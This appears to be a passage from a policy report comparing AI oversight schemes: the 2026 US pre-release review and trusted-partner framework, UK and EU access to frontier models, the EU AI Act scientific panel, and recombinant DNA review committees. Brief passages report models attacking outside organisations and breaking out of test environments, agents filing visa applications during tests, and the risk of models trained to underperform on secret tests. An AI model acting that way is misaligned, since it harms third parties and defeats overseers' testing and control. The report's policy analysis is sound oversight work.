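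## The United States review framework and its trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered AI developers a voluntary arrangement. A developer could show the government a powerful model before release, and the two would then choose its first outside users together. Officials applied a version of this to OpenAI within the month, before they had written the rules. They finished the rules in August but had not published them by mid-October.

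### What the order provides

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if it could help someone design a biological virus.

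| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests and the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other agencies | 60 days |
| Designate a covered frontier model | The NSA Director, after consulting White House advisers, CISA and others | None |
| Let the government use the model early | The developer, which may decline | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
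| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | None |
| Release the model generally | The developer | None |

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government could test it from 2 August. The banks would start using it in September, and the public would have to wait until a later date that the order leaves open. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

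The order does not define a trusted partner. It states only that early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and better protect critical infrastructure. A separate section tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's selection criterion for Project Glasswing had tended to miss such organisations. But the order contains no application procedure and no appeal, and its last section rules out any enforceable rights against the government, so a bank that officials left off the list could not use the order to sue.

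Early access may also come with obligations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns would-be partners that the government may ask them to disclose sensitive information and to keep collaborating with it.

The section on frontier models ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because he invoked no statute allowing it. The disclaimer did not limit agencies' existing powers under other laws, which the order expressly preserves. Commerce therefore probably did not breach the order when it used its export powers against Anthropic on 12 June, though the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration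 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the order and the action a stark contradiction. A developer who read the order on 2 June would still have had little warning that Commerce would act this way.

Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model is covered. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask the government. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could presumably learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning why.

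### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first company to go through something like this process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. OpenAI had been planning a general launch.

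In the last week of June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report in The Information. OpenAI had already shown its plans to senior officials, but Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies. The order gives Lutnick's Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute.

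The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that some could access the model through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models. OpenAI did not name any of the companies.

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the participants. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Altman's memo supports Axios' account. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained who proposed the companies, and a veto over OpenAI's proposals would be a smaller power than drawing up the list.

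The limit applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest. Sol was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, so the government had an obvious reason to test it first. But Terra, the mid-priced version, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. Holding Terra back did little for security unless it was much better at hacking than its general performance suggests.

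Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Reuters, in a story carried by TechCentral, reported that OpenAI was concerned such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as hoping the process would not become "the long-term default".

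OpenAI itself vets applicants for its most permissive cyber models, so Altman was objecting more to who chose the customers than to the practice of choosing them. His objection still had merit, because a security firm that OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic, but if the government controls early access to both companies' models, a refusal by officials could shut the firm out of both.

The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The restriction had lasted 12 days, a modest delay for most customers. It is hard to judge whether the restriction made anyone safer, because neither OpenAI nor the government has said what the extra testing found or which flaws the 20 companies repaired in the meantime.

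Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. No export order forced the company to limit the launch. But when OpenAI agreed, Anthropic's models were still under Lutnick's order and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone, so OpenAI could hardly have assumed that it was free to refuse.

### The partner list and the unpublished framework

By 18 July some journalists saw the arrangement as government control. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House had described a much milder role in June, when a spokesperson told The Information that it was collaborating with the laboratories to develop "shared approaches". Altman's memo and Annex A, Lutnick's list of organisations that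 could use Mythos 5, are good evidence that officials controlled who got access first, but they do not show that officials kept choosing customers after a model went on general sale.

Companies that wanted to become trusted partners had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A water utility can read Anthropic's published requirements for its own cyber programme and see which ones it doesn't meet, but it has no such document for the government's list and may not know whether to apply to the developer, CISA or the White House.

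Officials completed the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe the contents, and said the administration would discuss the framework with industry the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

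Some of the framework's contents leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. According to *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, three sources told Axios that developers would host a model under review in a secure environment, officials with clearance could use it, and the company's own employees would have only limited use of it for the 30 days.

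The limit on employees is the most surprising of these details, since the order does not mention one. If the leak is accurate, the framework partly covers the danger from a developer's use of its own model before release, which vetting outsiders misses. It would also slow the developer's work considerably. But this is a second-hand summary of anonymous accounts, and the actual rule may be narrower.

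The exemption for open models is harder to defend on security grounds. The government could still test a model before its developer publishes the weights, even though trusted partners cannot have early access once everyone can download them. Thinking Machines let four outside organisations test Inkling before publication. The exemption does spare small open developers a review they might struggle to afford, and it probably made the framework easier for open-model companies to accept.

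*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Large companies had read it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Large companies could therefore plan their launches around rules that start-ups had not seen but might one day have to follow.

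The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when the legal site Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, said it remained unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### British access to American models

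In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. A British official confirmed the request. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. The administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before developers shared them with partners abroad.

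As a result, Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Nobody has reported a formal order like the one in June, so an informal request seems to have been enough.

Testing in the United States first makes some sense. Every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model gives spies another target, and a US agency might find a fault that should delay all sharing. But the institute probably accounted for only a small part of the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. He is hardly neutral about the institute, but his point about the companies does not depend on his neutrality. The request also deprived the United States of a second opinion from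 what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body of its kind.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan announced the change the next day. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the public account comes mostly from the British side.

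In a Bloomberg interview carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, because Britain regained its access through a minister's persuasion, and an ally with less influence in Washington would have no published rule to appeal to.

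According to the same story, the British government used frontier AI in two pilot projects to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Such an ally could lose this use of the technology. Testing a model before release and using one to repair government systems are separate kinds of access, but the US government can restrict both, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

### The case for a security-led review

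Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber had changed the administration's view of how closely the government needed to follow new models. If the government sees such a model 30 days before anyone outside the developer, it can repair its own systems and warn the operators of power grids and banks. The Congressional Research Service also says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, that the review may reveal vulnerabilities and routes to abuse earlier.

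The NSA is a reasonable choice to run the tests. It knows which systems foreign governments are attacking and how, and it cannot share much of this with a company or a university panel. Secrecy also protects the tests. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks worry the Americans most.

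Government help with choosing partners could also make early access more useful, because repairs had become the bottleneck for Glasswing's first partners. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies would divide up the search for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which to repair first. Organisations that can take part in this work are sensible candidates for early access, and officials may know better than a developer which small utility supplies a military base.

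An informal arrangement can also start quickly. Congress might take years to pass a licensing law, and models would keep advancing in the meantime. Even the Center for American Progress, a fierce critic of this administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

These arguments are much stronger for keeping the tests secret than for keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who may apply to be a trusted partner, what security an applicant needs, how long a decision takes and how to contest a refusal, and none of this would give an attacker useful information about the models.

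### The case against it

Critics on both sides of American politics doubt that the review is voluntary. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, described it as an involuntary approval system in all but name and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Mondaq, more cautiously, expects that a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation, which may make participation nearly compulsory.

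A licensing law would in some ways treat companies better, because it would normally set out criteria and let companies challenge decisions in court. A developer that "volunteers" to delay a launch has no official decision to challenge, and suing over a request would antagonise the officials who review its next model. Courts may therefore never consider Just Security's objection that they would quickly stop a mandatory scheme that had no statute behind it.

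The power to choose partners also invites favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or approving one company's model while blocking a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But if officials did favour an ally, the present secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out. Before Trump signed the order, the free-market James Madison Institute had warned more broadly that any regulatory choke point eventually becomes a tool of political power.

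The government also has its own interests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore reviews models for which its own government is a large customer. This doesn't necessarily distort its tests, but an agency that finds a model useful for spying might not be eager for others to get it soon.

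Some critics think the review is too weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review may leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find problems. The government would also be collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in its own systems, which would make those systems attractive to thieves. Funding is also in doubt, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the coming financial year.

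The Blaze raises the opposite worry, that a month's pause gives China time to catch up. A month's delay alone seems tolerable while American developers are some months ahead. It would matter more if the limit on employees' use also held up work on the next model, or if reviews regularly overran.

Most of the critics want some testing but differ over who should do it. The James Madison Institute preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that later examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test models before release since 2024. Companies could send it each significantly stronger model a few weeks before release without any new law. This would separate testing from the choice of customers, but it would not remove politics, since the centre belongs to the department that issued the June export order.

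The Center for American Progress wants Congress to legislate instead. Under its proposal, a president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction, which developers could challenge in court and Congress could overturn. This would address the worst abuses better than changing the testing agency. It would not by itself give a rejected hospital a fair hearing, because the protections cover restrictions on models and the hospital is objecting to being left off a list.

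### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

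Clayton's first priority has been incidents, and he wants a process for companies to promptly report harm done by their models. The task force is considering making such reports mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Of AI products that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." In December the task force and the companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography and repeated the government's view that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

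At its first meeting, the task force commissioned the president's council of science and technology advisers to study three areas of risk, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. The areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them. The second would take the government beyond the hacking abilities that define a covered frontier model. The council will assess kinds of risk rather than judge whether a particular laboratory or utility should have a particular model.

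According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already work under such a body, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could bring technical knowledge and act faster than Congress. If it also chose the trusted partners, the largest developers would jointly decide which companies, including some of their competitors, could use the best models first.

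## The European Union's scientific panel

Since June 2026 the European Union has had a panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI, including frontier models. Article 68 of the AI Act of 2024 creates the panel, so its role does not depend on developers agreeing to take part. The panel advises the AI Office, through which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's page about the panel lists its main tasks as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and test models, and helping national authorities.

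A model "with systemic risk" is, roughly, one of the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could harm people across the Union. Its developer must test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

### Members and their independence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, whom the Commission selects after a public call. If there are suitable applicants, the Commission must appoint one to three nationals from each member state and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

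The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025 and appointed 60 on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own full powers began a year later. The delay was awkward because the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

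All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and 49 of the 60 members meet the nationality rule, one more than the minimum. The others include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. Most members work at universities. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

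During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment is allowed. Each member publishes a declaration of interests, including relevant circumstances of close family, and updates it when something changes. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules. Companies give their views through a separate advisory forum, so the panel has no developer reviewing cases alongside the experts, unlike the Stanford board, which would have had one.

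Contracts held by a member's employer are harder to judge. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. The agreement is with Apollo rather than with him, so the Commission has to decide whether it could affect his independence. A strict answer could exclude many of the few people outside the companies who have tested unreleased frontier models, because they work for organisations with agreements like Apollo's.

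The panel depends more on the Commission than on the companies. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, provides the secretariat and chooses who works on each task. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so a member who prepares an unrequested warning apparently does so unpaid. But the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on a warning without the Commission's permission.

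### How the panel issues an alert

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. If a developer had not declared that its model meets those conditions, an alert could bring the model under the stricter duties.

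In a hypothetical case, a panel member who studies cyberattacks finds that a new model can write working attacks on the control software of water pumps used in a dozen European countries. She can begin drafting an alert at once. She may also want to know whether the developer saw the same behaviour in its own tests, but the panel can't demand the results itself.

To get information from a developer, the panel member leading the task must first win the support of a third of the panel's members (20 when the panel is full). She must then show the AI Office that she needs the information to do the work and is asking for no more than necessary. The office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees, the Commission can formally request the information from the developer, and only she and her appointed contributors may see the reply. The office can reject her request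 to protect the developer's trade secrets, but it must give reasons.

An alert needs a majority of all the members, so at least 31 votes on a full panel. It must include the developer's point of contact, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons. In this case, the panel would explain which attacks worked and how many water companies use the software. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it there.

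The AI Office then has another two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks for further information, the count starts again only once it has received that information. Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it goes ahead, three panel members help the Commission prepare its measures.

The regulation does not require the office to tell the panel why it closed an alert. It requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, except for confidential material, but does not mention alerts by name. The office could therefore close an alert without the public knowing that experts had raised one. The panel would then lack even the publicity that the Stanford board was meant to rely on.

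The majority requirement protects a developer from one expert's mistake. It could also delay an urgent warning, since specialists in law or medical devices may hesitate to vote on an attack they can't assess. However, the Commission can investigate a model without waiting for an alert.

### Access to models and orders to restrict them

The Commission's powers range from a request for documents to an order that takes a model off the European market.

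| Power | What the Commission can require | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and data from the developer | The request states its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model for testing | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Compliance, risk reduction, restricted availability, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
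| Interim measures | Keeping a model off the market, for example | Urgency, and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls access to the model the most significant part of the evaluation power. Article 92 mentions APIs and source code, and says that the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission may ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, the ability to change the model's state during a test, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also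 make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try.

On paper, this is far more than OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November. A developer that refuses access under Article 92 risks a fine.

The Commission may appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation. It must first consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, staff or funding. It must also check how the expert would protect the developer's secrets. The developer may object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the choice. These checks seem better suited to the work than the rules for joining the panel, because an evaluator may handle a file valuable enough to be a target for theft.

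Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. It also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall extends to customers who already have the model. For a model offered through an API, the two have much the same effect, because the developer can close its service to European users. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

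The July regulation adds interim measures for emergencies, which the Commission can order before it opens proceedings. To order them, the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer broke the Act, so it could not use them against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with every duty. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

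### Open-weight models with systemic risk

The Act excuses some open-source developers from some of the paperwork, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the news site Arab48's summary of the Commission's guidance. A developer who publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties to test it, reduce risks and report incidents as the developer of a closed one. Open developers of every size must also respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

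Equal duties for open and closed models make sense, since a dangerous ability is no safer when anyone can download the model. But once a developer has published the weights, it cannot monitor or recall every copy, and it learns of an incident only if someone reports it. The Commission therefore has most of its influence over an open model before release, when it may know little about the model.

Once a model is released, the panel can investigate it more easily if its weights are open. A member can download the model, test it and gather evidence for an alert without asking the AI Office for anything. With a closed model, she may have only the public version and whatever the developer publishes.

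### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use them early. The Commission sent its first requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the security, outside testing and monitoring of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

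The Commission at first named no recipients. In October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

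The panel held a special meeting on these incidents on 9 October. It then contributed questions to a second round of requests, which the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, say whether each case had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give her office a full picture.

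The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced a fine, an evaluation under Article 92 or an order restricting a model.

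No one has announced a qualified alert either. An alert would have added little, because the incidents were already public and the AI Office was already asking about them. Alerts are more useful for dangers the office has missed. The panel first met in person on 23 November and is still deciding what to work on. Its first areas include cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. This argument looks stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one the company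 has never released. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over a developer's riskiest experiments until the developer decides to sell the result.

### No power to choose users

The panel and the Commission deal with models and their developers. The Act does not let the panel decide which hospital, laboratory or security firm may use a model, and the developer keeps that choice.

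If Anthropic refused a hospital in Lyon access to Mythos 5.2, the hospital could not appeal to the panel. The Act lets businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own systems complain to the AI Office, but only about breaches of the Act, such as missing technical documentation. Refusing a customer is not in itself a breach. The panel could warn that Mythos was dangerous, but that would probably make the hospital less likely to get access.

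Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This opinion is not a legal ruling, but it is hard to reconcile with schemes like Project Glasswing.

The Act might allow such a scheme through binding commitments. A developer under investigation could offer to supply a model only to organisations that meet certain security standards, and the Commission could ask panel members whether those standards were adequate. The Commission could then penalise the developer for supplying organisations that didn't meet them. But the developer would still decide on applications, and a qualified hospital that it turned down would have no right to the model unless the commitments granted that right.

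## Committees for recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogen research

Unlike the EU's scientific panel, committees in biology have long judged individual requests. In the United States, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) reviewed individual genetic experiments from the 1970s until 2019. In 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on whether two teams should publish bird flu research they had already finished. Both committees were advisory, but the RAC had far more influence over what scientists did, mainly because the agency it advised also funded their work.

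### From the moratorium to the first guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s scientists learned to put it into bacteria, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread a harmful gene. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would study the hazards, find ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year.

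NIH established the RAC on 7 October 1974, according to the National Organization for Rare Disorders' *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*. About 140 people, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians, attended the international meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed on voluntary rules that let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. The RAC then worked out detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976 after a public meeting.

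The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists seem to have kept to it. This was probably largely because few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and the people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. The moratorium also lasted only months. In the letter calling for it, Berg's group had also asked for a committee and a meeting, so scientists could expect the pause to end in rules they could work under.

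### How the RAC reviewed experiments

The early Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) consisted almost entirely of scientists. In December 1978, the government added 14 members, six of them non-biologists, to comply with a new version of the guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By the 1990s, the RAC had 25 members.

A scientist who wanted to do something that the guidelines prohibited or did not cover needed a decision on that case. The RAC discussed the request in open session, along with any public comments, and made a recommendation to the NIH Director, who decided. Unlike the developer in the Stanford proposal, the Director was not ruling on access to his own work, and he controlled money that the scientist wanted.

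NIH is not a regulatory agency and could not make binding law, so it made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its grants. The condition applied to a whole institution, so a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines even in projects that a company or charity paid for. One advantage of lacking legal power was that NIH could amend the guidelines much more easily than a regulator could amend a regulation, and it did so many times.

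A case from 1980 shows both the strength and the limits of this arrangement. An American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on humans, in Italy and Israel, beyond the practical reach of American reviewers. He was later censured for misleading regulators, and NIH barred him from its funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The penalty came too late to protect the patients, but other NIH-funded scientists could see from it that they might lose their funding over experiments done abroad.

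The funding condition did not cover companies that took no NIH money. In the 1970s and early 1980s, members of Congress proposed several bills that would have turned the guidelines into regulations and applied them to privately funded research. Some would also have created a national commission. The Institute of Medicine points out that this would have reduced the role of NIH and of scientific experts. None of the bills became law. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and those hoping to reassure neighbours or investors had some reason to do so.

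### Local biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees, which universities, hospitals and research institutes run themselves, reviewed most proposals because the RAC could not have read every one in the country. According to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009), such a committee must have at least five members, who together have experience of recombinant DNA technology and can assess risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other connection with the institution.

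The two outsiders represent the surrounding community, which would suffer first if something escaped. On a committee of five, the three insiders can always outvote them, and those insiders may be friends of the applicant or depend on the same department for their budgets. The guidelines address the most obvious conflict of interest by barring members from reviewing their own projects. Outsiders can still ask awkward questions and object openly, which is useful, but less so than being able to block a project.

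Members of a local committee know the building, can inspect the laboratory, and will hear if a technician has been careless. But each committee sees only its own institution's cases, so two universities may treat the same experiment differently without either noticing. NIH partly corrects for this by setting the categories of experiment nationally. Institutions must register their committees with NIH and report changes in membership every year.

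In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and widen what these committees do. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave people until 19 October to respond. The new policy would cover laboratory research with any biohazard, including genetically unmodified viruses and toxins, and would reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Committees would keep at least two unaffiliated members, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. NIH also proposes a centre to analyse data on laboratory incidents, which could help committees learn from accidents at other institutions.

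### From single cases to categories of risk

NIH soon relaxed some of the early rules as experience accumulated. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

Over time NIH sorted experiments into tiers, and only the most worrying went to the national committee. NIH (2002) published a version with roughly the following structure.

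| Type of experiment | Review required |
|---|---|
| "Major actions", such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need against it | RAC review, then approval by the NIH Director and the local committee |
| Copying genes for extremely potent toxins | Approval by NIH staff and the local committee |
| Putting recombinant DNA into people | RAC review, and approval by the local committee and a research ethics board, before anyone enrols |
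| Most other work with disease-causing organisms | Approval by the local committee before the work begins |
| Lower-risk work | Notice to the local committee when the work begins |
| Exempt work | None |

Decisions in the second tier also set precedents. Once the Director had approved a major action, NIH staff and the local committee could together approve an equivalent experiment without repeating the full national review, so the expert committee considered each new question only once.

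An AI access committee could work in much the same way. It might consider the first few requests for hosted weights individually, then let staff handle similar ones. But the biologists had an easier task in one respect, because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same organism in 1980 as in 1975. Five years of safe work with it were good evidence that further work would be safe. A frontier model may be replaced by a considerably more capable one within months, so a category based on safe experience with the old model would need to be checked each time a new model came under it.

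### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

As local committees took over the review of ordinary laboratory work, the RAC turned mainly to gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients to treat disease. For some years it reviewed and approved individual trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve them and, unlike the RAC, had legal authority over the trials regardless of who paid for them.

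In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approval of these trials to the FDA. People objected, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), published that November, set out a milder plan. NIH would keep the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15. The committee would still discuss novel trials in public but would no longer approve individual ones. NIH's account of the change, published the next year, gives public opinion as one reason NIH softened its plan.

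The committee later grew again, to 21 members, including researchers, ethicists and public representatives, according to a news item reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. It received 50 to 100 trial proposals a year and picked about a fifth of them for public discussion, but every NIH-funded researcher proposing a trial had to submit a thick application.

In 2014, a committee of the Institute of Medicine suggested that only exceptional trials get additional public review, at the request of the NIH Director's office. All trials would still be registered with NIH. Under the committee's criteria, a trial might qualify for review if, for example, it used a way of delivering genes that nobody had yet tried in people.

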